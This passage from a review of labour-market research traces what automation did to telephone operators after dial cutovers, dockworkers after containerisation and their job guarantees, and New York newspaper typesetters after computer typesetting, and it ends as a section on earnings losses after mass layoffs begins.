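The linked records give little support to ETHW's account, in which many operators moved to switchboards in office buildings and others left work to become wives or mothers, as a description of what the cutovers caused. The number of private switchboard operators grew from about 6,000 in 1920 to 41,000 in 1940, but a cutover raised an operator's chance of doing this work by only 0.3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cutovers had no detectable effect on whether younger operators married or had children. Unmarried operators over 25 may have been about 6 percentage points more likely to marry after a cutover, but the evidence for this is weak. Cutovers also slightly increased the share of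 operators who moved away, mainly among those who had been over 20 at the first census.

These estimates, like those from the other census studies, miss pay cuts within an occupation and spells out of work that ended before the next census. Many of the women in the 1933 survey had been through such a spell. The time since the cutover also varies, from a few months to nearly ten years.

In the sample of operators and neighbours, 71 percent of the women who were single at the first census had married by the next one, and only 41 percent of all the women were still working. The average effect on operators is therefore small partly because most of them would have left the job anyway. For a woman who intended to stay, the loss was probably much larger than the average.

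### The young women who came next

To study later cohorts, Feigenbaum and Gross used the full census from 1910 to 1940 to compare young women in each city before and after its cutover. This did not require linking individual records between censuses. They then compared the change with that in cities that stayed manual. They looked at white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group from which companies recruited most of their operators.

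The number of operators in this group began falling immediately, dropped by 50 to 80 percent, and had not recovered by 1940. Companies kept some experienced women for long-distance calls and other remaining work, and hired far fewer beginners. Operating had been a first job for young women, but by 1940 it was mainly a job for older women. Nationally, the share of telephone industry operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from 69 percent in 1920 to 28 percent in 1940, while the share who were married rose from 12 to 40 percent.

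Yet the share of young women with a job hardly changed after a cutover, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points from an average of about 40 percent. School attendance and marriage did not change measurably either. The employment estimate has a fairly wide margin of error. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 percent of all young women in the group. A fall in employment of that size is close to the limit of what the data can rule out with 90 percent confidence, and Feigenbaum and Gross cannot rule it out at the usual 95 percent. Their other checks make a large fall unlikely. The result held for cities with continuous newspaper coverage, for women aged 26 to 35, and for larger cities, where they used AT&T's own figures on the spread of dial service.

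Among young women who were working, the share employed as operators fell by 1.51 points after a cutover. Other jobs grew by about as much:

- restaurant work, +0.81 points
- typing, stenography and secretarial work, +0.52
- beauty parlours, +0.12
- operating office machines, +0.05, although this estimate is weaker

If the women had spread out in proportion to the jobs that young women already held, restaurant work would have grown by about 0.06 points and secretarial work by 0.18. Both grew by more than that, so something was drawing the women to these occupations in particular.

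Not all the replacement jobs paid as well. Women aged 21 to 25 often became typists and stenographers, who earned about as much as operators. Those aged 16 to 20 were more likely to wait on tables, which paid less. The average occupation score of working women in this younger group fell by about 2 percent. Most of them would never have been operators, so the loss to those who missed out was probably much greater. Nobody has followed these teenagers into later life. Some may have moved to better jobs within a few years, as young people often do, and the census comparison would not show it.

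In English bootmaking, the men already in the trade had mostly stayed in it, while young men had to find other work. Young American women also had to find other work, and on the whole they did, but many established operators lost their careers as well. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the difference between the younger women and the established operators to age. An operator of 30 had spent years acquiring skills that hardly any other employer needed, while a girl of 16 had not yet committed herself to an occupation.

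### Why employment held up

Feigenbaum and Gross considered several reasons why the loss of so many openings might not have reduced young women's employment. One is that young women accepted lower pay until employers were willing to hire them all. To test this, Feigenbaum and Gross compared weekly wages in the 1940 census across cities with and without recent cutovers, between younger and older women, and between young women and men, and found no systematic fall in wages. But with only 72 cutovers in this comparison, they could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction, so the evidence against a modest pay cut is weak.

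Young white women's share of the growing occupations did not rise, which suggests that would-be operators did not push other women out of jobs. Such displacement was plausible because AT&T refused to hire Black women, so white women who could no longer become operators might have taken jobs from Black women elsewhere.

The dial itself created few jobs for young women, since the technicians who looked after the machines were nearly all men and other telephone jobs for young women did not grow. Companies generally raised their rates at a cutover, so cheaper telephone service is unlikely to have helped other businesses expand. The time saved was also trivial, at less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. The numbers of electricians, mechanics and truck drivers per head did not change at cutovers, which suggests that the spread of electricity or motor vehicles did not coincide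 with them.

The remaining explanation is that employers found new uses for young women who would otherwise have gone to the telephone company. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had employed no secretaries or typists up to 1900. A doctor might have hired a stenographer to take notes on patients, for example. Stenography was an old job but its use in medicine was new, so it counts only modestly as new work, meaning kinds of jobs that did not exist before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some doctors and lawyers had wanted such help for years but could not compete with the telephone company for staff.

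This explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on ruling out the others, and it covers only part of the recovery. Restaurants absorbed more of the young women than offices did, and the researchers found no similar move into new industries in restaurant work. Drug stores were beginning to serve food, but the researchers' data may be too coarse to show that sort of change. Restaurants may just as well have grown without any such change, or hired more women because they could pay them a little less.

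The recovery was also weaker in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, perhaps because factories hired mostly men and there were fewer offices to hire young women. In the cities where the first years of the Great Depression were most severe, young women's employment did fall after a cutover, and the deeper the local slump, the larger the effect. The Bell companies moved almost as large a share of their telephones to dial in the 1930s as in the 1920s, so many young women were looking for a first job in those conditions.

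## Dockworkers and the shipping container, 1960–2011

Dockworkers had strong unions, which won written guarantees of work or pay as containers spread in Britain and the United States, whereas telephone operators had at most a company's promise to keep its regular staff. Two British economists have traced a sample of dockworkers through forty years of census records, providing unusually good evidence of how a guarantee affected the people it covered.

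### From gangs to cranes

Before containers, gangs of dockworkers moved cargo on and off ships piece by piece, and a ship could spend weeks in port. *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2016) cites an estimate that port costs, mainly labour, made up half the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France, in 1960. In 1956 an American trucker, Malcolm McLean, sent 58 truck trailers by ship from Newark to Houston. His idea developed into the standard container. Shippers pack it inland and cranes lift it between truck, train and ship, so nobody at the port has to touch the goods inside.

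The first purpose-built container ship to reach Tilbury, downstream from London, docked in June 1968. Howson (2004) reports in *From 'Docker' to 'Terminal Operator'*, a thesis on the Port of London, that 15 men unloaded and reloaded the ship in 13 hours. Traditional cargo would have taken 176 men four or five days, or about thirty times as much labour, assuming eight-hour days. El-Sahli and Upward (2017) report in *Off the Waterfront* that container ships first called at British ports in 1966, and that ten years later 80 percent of the trade that could go in containers was shipped that way.

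### The British dock labour scheme

British dockers had long been casual labourers. Crowds gathered at the "call", where foremen picked the men they wanted, and some men fought for a day's work. The National Dock Labour Scheme, which began in 1947, was meant to end this insecurity. In the ports it covered, only registered men could handle cargo, and only for registered employers. Boards run jointly by unions and employers controlled recruitment and discipline. A registered man who reported for work and found none received attendance money, and a levy on employers funded a top-up to bring his pay to a weekly minimum.

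Two later changes turned this into a job guarantee. From 1967, employers had to hire dockers permanently instead of by the day. In 1972, after a national strike that was partly about containers, the Jones–Aldington agreement barred compulsory redundancy (dismissing people whose jobs are no longer needed). If a firm closed, its dockers moved to other employers in the port, and the port authority had to take the rest.

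Employers could still pay men to leave, and a national severance scheme began in 1973. The number of registered dockers fell by 85 percent between 1965 and 1988.

| Registered dockers | 1965 | 1970 | 1975 | 1980 | 1985 | 1988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ports in the scheme | 63,615 | 44,588 | 31,884 | 23,110 | 11,892 | 9,530 |
| London | 25,309 | 16,573 | 9,825 | 5,793 | 2,648 | 1,759 |
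| Liverpool | 13,589 | 10,797 | 7,546 | 4,820 | 1,999 | 1,506 |

In London at least, mainly younger men took the money, because they could find other work. Employers had also stopped recruiting in the early 1970s, so the remaining workforce aged. In 1978 the Port of London Authority estimated that 1,278 of its 4,078 registered dockers could do only limited duties. By 1988 the average registered docker was 47.

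Meanwhile, shipping companies moved to ports outside the scheme, especially Felixstowe, which became the country's largest container port. By 1989, these ports handled about half of British trade by value. The guarantee was probably one reason for London's decline, but the Thames was also too shallow upstream of Tilbury for container ships.

Margaret Thatcher's government announced in April 1989 that it would abolish the scheme, and did so in July. Employers delayed a strike until a week after abolition, when the strikers no longer had any protection. Redundancy payments, which the government partly funded, started at £35,000 and fell over the next three years. More than 7,200 dockers had lost or given up their jobs by 1992, about three-quarters of the number registered in 1988. *The Greatest Game no more* (Turnbull and Wass, 1994) reports that union activists were prominent among them. Some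 redundant dockers returned to the docks as temporary workers, with none of their old security.

### Forty years of census records

El-Sahli and Upward used the Longitudinal Study of the Office for National Statistics, which follows everyone in England and Wales born on any of four dates in the year, slightly more than 1 percent of the population. The study links their census records from 1971 to 2011 and, unlike payroll records, includes people who are unemployed, sick or retired. The office found 83 percent of the men in the sample again in 1981, and about half of the rest had died.

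The sample had 397 men whose occupation in 1971 was "stevedore or dock labourer". El-Sahli and Upward first compared them with 51,706 other manual workers outside the transport industry. But the dockers were four years older on average, lived in areas with more unemployment, and were far more likely to be classed as unskilled (77 percent, against 16 percent). So the researchers estimated each man's probability of being a docker, called a propensity score, from his age, marital status, qualifications, region, skill class and neighbourhood. They then matched each docker with up to 100 men who had nearly the same score. Close enough matches existed for 361 dockers, drawn from a pool of 11,886 men. The estimated effect is the average gap between each docker's outcome and the weighted average outcome of his matches.

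The table gives the gaps in percentage points ("ns" again means not distinguishable from zero).

| Dockers compared with | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 | 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *All other manual workers* | | | | |
| Working | −0.9 (ns) | −17.4 | −14.5 | −17.8 |
| *Matched men* | | | | |
| Working | +6.8 | −1.1 (ns) | +5.7 (ns) | −1.2 (ns) |
| Unemployed | −6.4 | −1.8 (ns) | −1.0 (ns) | +0.7 (ns) |
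| Permanently sick or disabled | −0.2 (ns) | +4.0 (ns) | +0.6 (ns) | +0.4 (ns) |
| Changed occupation in the past ten years | −24.3 | +11.2 | −9.0 (ns) | no data |
| Died since 1971 | −2.6 (ns) | −2.9 (ns) | −4.5 (ns) | −2.9 (ns) |

In 1981, when the guarantee was in force, about 73 percent of the dockers were working, compared with 67 percent of the matched men. Of those with a job in both 1971 and 1981, 46 percent of the dockers had changed occupation, against 70 percent of the matched men. After abolition this reversed. Between 1981 and 1991 about 71 percent of the dockers who were still working changed occupation, against 60 percent of the matched men. (El-Sahli and Upward's summary for an LSE blog states that dockers were more likely than the comparison group to have kept their occupation in 1991, but their published estimates show the opposite.)

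Dock work shrank by almost half between 1971 and 1981 because hardly anyone joined it. Of the 36 manual occupations that El-Sahli and Upward compared, it had the lowest rate of entry but also one of the lowest rates of exit.

After the guarantee ended in 1989, the dockers were no less likely than the matched men to be working in 1991, 2001 or 2011, and no more likely to have died or moved house. El-Sahli and Upward conclude that job protection can reduce the long-term harm to workers as well as delay it.

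### How far to trust the result

The reassuring result depends heavily on the comparison group. In 1991 dockers were 17 percentage points less likely to be working than other manual workers, but only 1 point less likely than the matched men. Unskilled British men did very badly in the 1980s, and only 41 percent of the matched men were working in 1991, compared with 58 percent of other manual workers. El-Sahli and Upward conclude only that dockers fared "no worse" than similar men.

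Adjusting for age is clearly right, since older men are more likely to have retired, but adjusting for skill is more doubtful. Dockers earned about 30 percent more than the average British man in the mid-1960s, partly because the work was dangerous, and a reader of the LSE blog questioned whether dock work was comparable to unskilled work elsewhere. If it was not, dockers would have done better without containers than the matched men did, and the true gap is between 1 and 17 points. It is probably nearer 1, because age and local unemployment would account for a good part of the difference.

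The men's ages also limit what the study can show about abolition. The dockers were 43 on average in 1971, so a typical survivor was in his early sixties in 1991 and had few working years left to lose. Dockers who were 30 or younger in 1971 had the most to lose from abolition, but there can't have been many of them in a sample of this size. They had also gained even more than the others from the guarantee in 1981. With only 361 dockers, the 1991 estimate has a wide margin of error, from an 8-point disadvantage to a 5-point advantage.

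The biggest gap in the data is earnings. By 1988 the average registered docker earned nearly £150 a week more than other manual workers, according to figures Howson cites. A man who left for an ordinary manual job might have lost about £7,800 a year, and the maximum payment of £35,000 would have covered about four and a half years of that loss. The census would show no loss for him, or for a docker rehired as a temporary worker on worse terms. El-Sahli and Upward acknowledge that the men may have suffered wage losses, because American research suggests that most long-run losses after displacement come from lower wages.

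The study also misses the men who left before 1971, when the register was already about 30 percent smaller than in 1965. El-Sahli and Upward argue that if the men with the best prospects left first, the results would look worse than they should, and the later pattern of severance in London supports their argument. But men pushed out in the first years of containers may have done badly, and these data would not show it.

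Port workers who weren't dockers, and so weren't covered by the guarantee, provide some evidence that the guarantee itself made the difference. El-Sahli and Upward matched 409 of these men with similar workers in other industries. In 1981 their employment was almost the same as their matches', without the 7-point advantage the dockers had. It was slightly lower from 1991 on, but the gap was statistically significant only in 2011, at 7 points. By then a typical man in this group would have been in his eighties, so that gap comes from the few who had been young in 1971 and is weak evidence about the group as a whole.

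British coal miners, who lost their jobs mainly for political and economic reasons, did much worse. Fieldhouse and Hollywood used the same census data and found that only a third of men who were miners in 1981 were working in 1991, compared with half of other men the same age.

The places around the ports did worse than the dockers. El-Sahli and Upward compared 1,366 local districts in England and Wales. Districts with a major port had about the same employment rate as others in 1961 and 1971, then fell behind. Relative to 1961, the gap had widened by 2.3 percentage points in 1981, 5.2 in 2001 and 4.1 in 2011. But men who had worked in those districts in 1971 were about as likely to be working in later censuses as similar men elsewhere. Much of the loss may therefore have fallen on people who started work later, after the docks and the factories and warehouses beside them had gone. Containers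 may not have been the only cause, because manufacturing had grown unusually fast in port districts in the 1960s and then collapsed nationwide.

### The West Coast agreement

American dockworkers, called longshoremen, had no national scheme. On the Pacific coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union had won rules that limited the weight of each load, set the number of men in a gang and required some cargo to be handled more times than necessary. In October 1960 the union gave up most of these rules in exchange for money. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers, whom the association represents, bring in labour-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary men, provided they did not speed up the work of the men who remained.

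In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, bringing the total to $29 million. Part of the money was for early retirement, lump sums at retirement, and death and disability benefits. The rest guaranteed a set number of hours' pay per week, but only if new methods, rather than a slump in trade, had reduced the work. If the fund ran short, the union's members would get proportionately less. Employers could also withhold up to $13,650 for each day of an unauthorised strike. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977), only fully registered men qualified for the benefits, and employers could not lay them off because of higher productivity.

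Trade boomed in the early 1960s, and the guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week was hardly needed. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history page, reports that $13 million remained in the fund when the agreement ended in 1966. The union paid each of 10,000 full-time men a $1,200 bonus. The next agreement raised the lump sum at retirement to $13,000 and dropped the guarantee.

This turned out to be bad timing, because containers took over much of the work in the late 1960s. The number of longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the coast fell from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. Container work was the main issue in a strike that closed the ports for 134 days in 1971 and 1972. The two sides disagreed in particular about who should pack and unpack the boxes, since employers could move that work away from the docks. The bureau's *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July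 1975* (1974) describes the settlement. It guaranteed fully registered "Class A" men 36 hours' pay a week and probationary "Class B" men 18. It capped employers' total liability at $5.2 million a year, or about $350 for each of the union's roughly 15,000 longshore members. A new contract in 1973 allowed the registered workforce to shrink only through attrition, unless both sides agreed to a cut.

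Lincoln Fairley, who had been the union's research director and took part in the 1960 negotiations, later wrote a book about the agreement. Air Freight News quotes him as saying in 1979 that longshoremen had suffered only "a temporary setback", which he blamed more on unforeseen events than on the plan itself. He was not a neutral judge, but the registered men seem to have kept their jobs.

### Guaranteed income on the East Coast

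On the East Coast a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, had resisted containers since 1958. An arbitration award in 1960 made New York employers pay a royalty of 35 cents to $1 on each ton of container cargo, to compensate longshoremen for lost work. The larger bargain came in early 1965. The standard gang would shrink from 20 men to 18 in 1966 and 17 in 1967, and in return New York longshoremen would receive at least 1,600 hours' pay a year, even if there was less work (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71*, 1972).

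The employers paid the difference between the guarantee and what a worker had received in wages, holiday and vacation pay, and unemployment benefits. They deducted eight hours' pay for every day he was unavailable or refused work. In 1969 the guarantee in New York rose to 2,080 hours, a full year of 40-hour weeks. Other ports had less traffic, and their employers said they could not afford as much. Philadelphia and Baltimore settled on 1,800 hours, and Hampton Roads, Virginia, on 1,600, later raised to 1,700. Boston matched New York but excluded anyone hired after October 1, 1968. The bureau did not publish the total cost.

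To qualify for the guarantee, a man generally had to have been paid for at least 700 hours, about 17 full weeks, in an earlier contract year. This rule excluded many casual workers. Since 1955, New York employers had also had to hire "regulars", who were attached to a particular pier, before "extras". Extras were therefore the first to lose work when a pier needed fewer men, and those who fell below 700 hours would lose the guarantee as well. New York law allows the port's commission to strike a longshoreman off the register for working too few days, but the commission must count guaranteed pay as work. Regulars can therefore stay on the register through a slack year, a protection that casual workers lack.

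It isn't clear what became of the casual workers on either coast, because the bureau's chronologies record contracts and do not follow individuals. Unregistered men received nothing under the Pacific agreements. The bureau noted that joint limits on hiring had softened the effect on the regular workforce in the Pacific ports, which probably meant that casual men, and young men who would otherwise have been hired, bore much of the loss. Something similar happened to young telephone operators and to would-be bootmakers in England.

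### The pay of those who stayed

Longshoremen who kept their registration eventually did well. On the Pacific coast, fully registered men were paid for an average of 1,509 hours in 1977 and 2,096 in 1997, according to the Pacific Maritime Association (1998). The association suggested that the smaller workforce was one reason. Talley (2002), in *Dockworker Earnings, Containerisation, and Shipping Deregulation*, estimated that the hourly wages of American union dockworkers rose by 14.3 percent after Congress deregulated shipping in 1984, and by about 33 percent in the Northeast. He attributed this to greater bargaining power. Ports needed more dockworkers as trade grew, and each man worked with so much expensive machinery that employers were less willing to risk a strike.

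By 2025, registered Pacific coast longshoremen with at least 2,000 paid hours earned an average of $225,848 a year, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025). The association represents employers, who have an interest in showing how well they pay, and its figure excludes casual workers and anyone with fewer hours. The pay guarantee still exists, with employers' liability capped at $50 million in 2023–24. In January 2025, longshoremen on the East and Gulf coasts settled a contract that raises wages by 62 percent over six years and extends their protections against automation, according to Jacobin's *What the Longshore Union Deal Means for Workers* (2025).

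Most of the people earning these wages were hired long after 1960, though, and there were far fewer jobs to share the gains.

### The places around the container ports

Brooks and colleagues studied how containers affected American counties between 1950 and 2010. Ports may have invested in containers where they already expected growth, so a simple comparison of counties would be misleading. The researchers used the depth of harbours in 1953 to estimate the effect. Container ships sit deeper in the water than older cargo ships, so naturally deep harbours were cheaper to convert. Before containers, depth beyond about 25 or 30 feet had been of little use. Counties near very deep harbours therefore got container ports partly by chance.

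The researchers estimate that being within 100 kilometres of a container port raised a county's population growth over the period by 47 percentage points, more than the average growth of all counties. Employment and wages also rose. The gains were largest near the ports and in counties that started with little manufacturing. These are preliminary results from a working paper.

*Rise of the Machines*, a conference poster by Gomtsyan, examines 55 American port areas between 1950 and 1980. Longshoremen's share of jobs fell most in areas that had started with more longshoremen, but unemployment also fell more there. The unemployment result is only weakly significant, and Gomtsyan could not identify the industries that provided the new jobs.

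The American and British results differ partly because they cover different places. The British districts had a major port in the 1960s, and many lost their trade to ports elsewhere. Brooks and colleagues measured the effect of being near a port that converted to containers, over a much wider area. Old waterfronts in America lost trade too. Manhattan had the largest port in the world in 1956 and no longer handles freight. Much of the growth around container ports came from people moving in, so a county could prosper without its former dockworkers sharing in the gains.

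## Newspaper typesetters and the computer, 1962–1990

In 1974 New York's newspaper printers won a guarantee of jobs for life, much like the British dockers', in return for letting employers automate as they liked. An anthropologist's interviews with some of them a few years later are good evidence of what it was like to keep a job after most of the work had gone. Much less is known about the printers who left or never had a guarantee.

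### From metal type to the reporter's keyboard

In the 1950s most newspapers still set type on Linotypes, which cast each line in metal. Printers then locked the lines into a page-sized frame. Publishers had begun to use teletypesetters, which ran a Linotype from punched paper tape. When a wire service supplied the tape, no local operator had to type the text.

Photocomposition, or "cold type", replaced metal type. A machine exposed images of letters on photographic paper. Printers cut up the paper, pasted it onto a board, and photographed the board to make the printing plate. Computers took over deciding where to break each line, but someone still had to type in the reporter's story. That step disappeared when newspapers gave reporters and editors keyboards and screens connected to the computer.

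A cold-type operator set four to ten times as much text as a Linotype operator, according to *Cold Type* (Hochwald 1988). The Linotype had improved on hand setting by about as much, but newspapers were growing quickly in the 1890s and needed more type. In the 1970s, by contrast, readers and advertisers were turning to television. New York had eight English-language dailies in 1960 and four in 1970.

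The computer keyboard also had the layout of an ordinary typewriter, unlike the Linotype keyboard, so any good typist could use the new machines. Barnett had argued that publishers kept printers on in the 1890s because output on a Linotype depended on the operator's skill.

### From strike to contract

The New York printers belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union. *Working-Class New York* (Freeman, 2000) describes the local as having a virtual veto over new machines in the composing rooms, where printers set type and made up pages. Its members were even paid for "bogus", which meant resetting advertisements that had arrived already set. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) says the printers then melted the new type down.

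In December 1962, after talks over pay and automation failed, Local 6 struck four newspapers, and the other four locked their printers out. The stoppage lasted 114 days. The settlement strictly limited the use of typesetting tape, banned layoffs caused by it and gave the printers a share of the savings. The *Times* hoped to move to computers in 1964, but in 1965 the publishers bargained away their right to new forms of automation. When the *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer in the mid-1960s, the union asked for half the wages the machine would save, and the paper gave it up, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*.

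By 1974 the publishers were in a stronger position. When *Daily News* printers began a slowdown, managers found that they could produce the paper without them and locked them out for 18 days. In *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, a 1981 interview published by History Matters, Helen Zalph, one of the printers, recalled that members of other unions crossed the picket line and some did the printers' work. She had doubted whether the printers would get back in at all.

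That July's agreement covered the *Times* and the *Daily News*. The publishers could automate without limit, ignore seniority in assigning and retraining workers, and leave jobs unfilled when printers left. They promised lifetime jobs to 1,785 regular printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Hochwald gives about 2,500, perhaps because she included the *Post*, which soon signed a similar contract. The union also gave up the right to strike. Its members approved the contract by 1,009 to 41, according to Time's *New York Goes Modern*. The contract ran for eleven years from 1973, and the two sides extended it to 1987 and then to 1990.

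Substitute typesetters had suffered most when the Linotype arrived, and the dockers' guarantees did not cover casual longshoremen. But in New York, the full-time substitute typesetters got permanent jobs.

The *Times* printed its last issue set on Linotypes on July 2, 1978.

### What the printers kept and what they lost

Hochwald interviewed 35 printers at the three remaining New York dailies between 1980 and 1982. Foremen and union representatives helped her pick every fourth or fifth name on the seniority lists, which makes the sample fairly representative of the people still working there. Their average age was 62, the oldest was 84, and 18 could already have retired.

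The printers' pay kept up with inflation or did slightly better. Under the 1974 contract they earned between $292 and $319 for a 34½-hour week, depending on the shift. By 1980–81 their base pay had reached $565, compared with $430 to $480 in the other newspaper crafts. Consumer prices rose by about three-quarters over those years.

But much of their work had gone. One foreman told Hochwald that each page had once taken 26 hours of printers' labour. He had cut that to 22 before automation by laying off substitutes, and by the early 1980s it was about eight. There was rarely enough typesetting to occupy everyone on a shift, so some printers took turns clocking in and going home, and their colleagues clocked them out later. Hochwald found the subject delicate because the men feared that the publishers would try to withdraw the guarantee.

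The union had insisted that every printer learn all the new equipment, partly so that managers could not later claim to need outside specialists. The basic course lasted six to eight weeks, and typists taught it. Afterwards the old specialists mostly did the following work:

| Before | After |
| --- | --- |
| Linotype operator | Typing advertisements, but not news stories |
| Hand compositor, who assembled the metal pages | Pasting up pages from photographic paper |
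| Proofreader | Counting computer symbols to work out each department's usage |
| Machinist, who repaired the Linotypes | Repairing the terminals and computer printers |

Only the machinists could now find work elsewhere more easily, because ordinary offices used the same equipment. The others' new skills were worth much less outside the newspaper. One former Linotype operator told Hochwald, "Any high school girl could do my job." The union had kept most women out of the composing room for a century, and its members felt humiliated doing what they regarded as women's work. They also resented being told not to correct mistakes they noticed, except in classified advertisements and obituaries. Zalph missed seeing everyone at work in one big room, and complained that printers no longer needed to know typefaces or type sizes because the computer handled both.

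One printer with 48 years in the composing room, however, preferred the new machines because they were cleaner and kept changing. Hochwald found less nostalgia than she had expected. When she asked which part of the change affected them most, printers first mentioned uncertainty about their jobs. Their job guarantee was for life, but the union had no guaranteed right to bargain once the contract expired, and few printers could have earned as much elsewhere. Promotions had nearly stopped because a foreman's post opened only when someone retired. Printers could also no longer take a union card to another city and find work there, as many had done when they were young.

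### The printers who left

The workforce shrank quickly despite the guarantee. The *Times* had 810 guaranteed printers in 1974 and at most 500 in 1980. Zalph said the *Daily News* was down to half its printers by 1981.

Even so, fewer retired than the publishers had expected. Printers were paid between $2,500 and $4,000 to leave, about two or three months' wages, and inflation soon reduced the value of these payments. A retired printer's pension and social security together came to only about half his former pay. Larger payments might not have persuaded many more. In 1978 the *Times* offered its pressmen, who ran the printing presses, between $15,000 and $29,000 to leave, and only 29 of them, about 5 percent, accepted.

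According to Hochwald, mostly younger regular printers took the money. The same had happened on the London docks. Her interviews cannot show how those printers fared, because she spoke only to people who had stayed. Rogers and Friedman had studied the same composing rooms shortly before in *Printers face automation* (1980), which compared those who retired early with those who did not. Hochwald cites their work when she notes that people had reasons other than money for staying.

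No study appears to have tracked typesetters' earnings against a comparison group. The wage scales are good evidence that guaranteed printers who stayed kept their pay, since the contract set it. But nobody can tell from surveys and interviews how much those who left lost, or whether those who stayed would have earned more by leaving for another trade at 40. Answering those questions would take a design like that of *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, which uses records on the whole Swedish population to compare people whose 1985 occupations later declined with otherwise similar people.

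The guarantee did not help the later cohort. New York newspapers took on no more apprentices after the 1960s. In 1980, each paper's computer department employed only 45 to 75 people, while its composing room still had 350 to 500. Much of the new typing work went to women in non-union shops, who earned little and had few benefits.

### Printers without a guarantee

Commercial printers, who produced books, leaflets and other jobs to order, did not have the lifetime guarantee that kept covered newspaper printers on full pay even when they had nothing to do. In New York the union got commercial printers to share the remaining work. A printer who had worked for about nine months, long enough to qualify for state unemployment insurance, could give up his job to a member whose benefits had run out. The union topped up the state payment from a fund that took about 16 percent of working printers'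 wages, so a printer who was out of work received around 80 percent of his usual income. About 1,200 printers in the region took part.

This kind of printing lasted longer as a trade than newspaper typesetting. In the Jacobin interview *As the Ink Fades* (Neuschatz and Brown), Michael Neuschatz, a typesetter in the early 1970s, blames the union as well as the machines for the trade's decline. By the end of the century, office workers were setting type at their own desks.

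Many American newspapers outside New York copied the New York contract, while some had already broken their unions. A 1987 study cited in *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs In the Printing Industry* found that the number of composing-room workers had fallen drastically across the industry and that many who remained did only paste-up. It does not cover where the others went.

The harshest outcome was in London. British newspaper unions had held out longer than New York's, and at the national papers printers still retyped what journalists had typed. The London *Times* stopped publishing for almost a year in 1978–79 in a dispute over new technology and staffing. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, moved its four national titles, including *The Times* and *The Sun*, to a new plant at Wapping in east London, where journalists typed directly into the computer. The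 print unions went on strike, and the company dismissed more than 5,000 people. Members of the electricians' union helped run the plant, and the papers kept appearing. The print unions gave up in February 1987 without winning the jobs back.

The people dismissed at Wapping included many press, distribution and clerical workers as well as typesetters. The number of dismissals does not show how many of them found other work or what they earned. But the dispute makes clear that New York's printers owed their pay in the 1980s to their contract, since publishers in both cities could produce a paper without printers. New York's publishers had still been willing to pay for labor peace, probably because they remembered the 114-day strike of 1962–63 and because the workforce was old enough to shrink fairly quickly on its own.

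### The decline of the union

Freeman calls the security that New York's printers and longshoremen had for the rest of their lives "a magnificent accomplishment of trade unionism", but notes that the unions generally failed to protect jobs for later generations. *The Decline of the Printers Union* (2020), by the far-left group Bolshevik Tendency, is much harsher, arguing that guarantees for existing members ensured only that the union would keep shrinking. The printers' union had 103,000 active members in 1960 and fewer than 50,000 by the time it merged with another union. At the New York *Times*, the number of union printers fell from 1,200 in 1960 to barely 300.

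Printers could once stop a newspaper by walking out, but the 1974 contract took that power away. When New York's pressmen struck for 88 days in 1978, the printers would have had to cross the picket line if the papers had kept publishing. The printers' union looked for a merger partner to restore its strength. In 1981 it rejected a merger with the Newspaper Guild, which represented journalists and office workers, and it later rejected one with the Teamsters, who represented delivery drivers in most cities. In 1986 it agreed to join the Communications Workers of America, the union of telephone workers, whose members had also lost many jobs to automation.

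## Factory workers after mass layoffs, from 1980

Nobody traced the pay of the printers who left New York's newspapers, but economists have followed the pay of many American factory workers who lost their jobs from 1980 onward. Most of this research uses mass layoffs, because a worker dismissed alone may have been a poor performer whose pay would have lagged anyway. An employer who cuts a third of the workforce has to let good workers go too, so the later pay of those laid off is a better measure of how much losing a job reduces earnings.

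These studies don't separate the effects of recessions, imports and new machines. Only studies that track particular machines, such as robots, can isolate the effect of technology.

### Pennsylvania in the 1980s

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992), which set the pattern for later studies, compared 9,568 Pennsylvania workers who left their firms between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. All of them had worked for the same firm since at least 1974, and half of those who left were 37 or younger. A departure counted as part of a mass layoff if the firm's workforce had fallen more than 30 percent below its late-1970s peak.

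Workers who left in mass layoffs were already earning less than expected three years before they left. The gap was about $1,000 in their last full quarter (in 1987 dollars). Six years after they left, it was still $1,500 a quarter, or 25 percent of their old pay, with little recovery after the third year. Every worker in the sample had some earnings in each calendar year, so most of this loss came from lower pay, not from people who had stopped working.

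People who left firms that weren't shrinking this way lost about half as much at first and recovered within three to five years. When the researchers allowed each worker's pay to grow at its own rate, in case employers had dismissed people whose pay was growing slowly, the estimated loss got larger.

The losses varied considerably by industry. Five years after leaving their jobs, workers from steel and other primary metals earned $11,200 a year less than expected, a loss equal to about half of what the average worker in the sample had earned. Workers from finance and services earned $2,530 a year less than expected.

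The local economy mattered too. In 1982 and 1983 unemployment averaged 13.5 percent in Pittsburgh and 8.5 percent in Philadelphia, and long-term earnings losses were about $700 a quarter larger around Pittsburgh. But Jacobson and colleagues estimated that the average loss would have been only 30 percent smaller if the whole state had done as well as Philadelphia. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, Couch and Placzek (2010) found smaller losses in Connecticut, of more than 30 percent of earnings at first and up to 15 percent after six years. They attribute the difference to the unusually high share of displaced Pennsylvanians who claimed unemployment insurance, because claimants had most of the losses in both states.

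### Deaths after job loss

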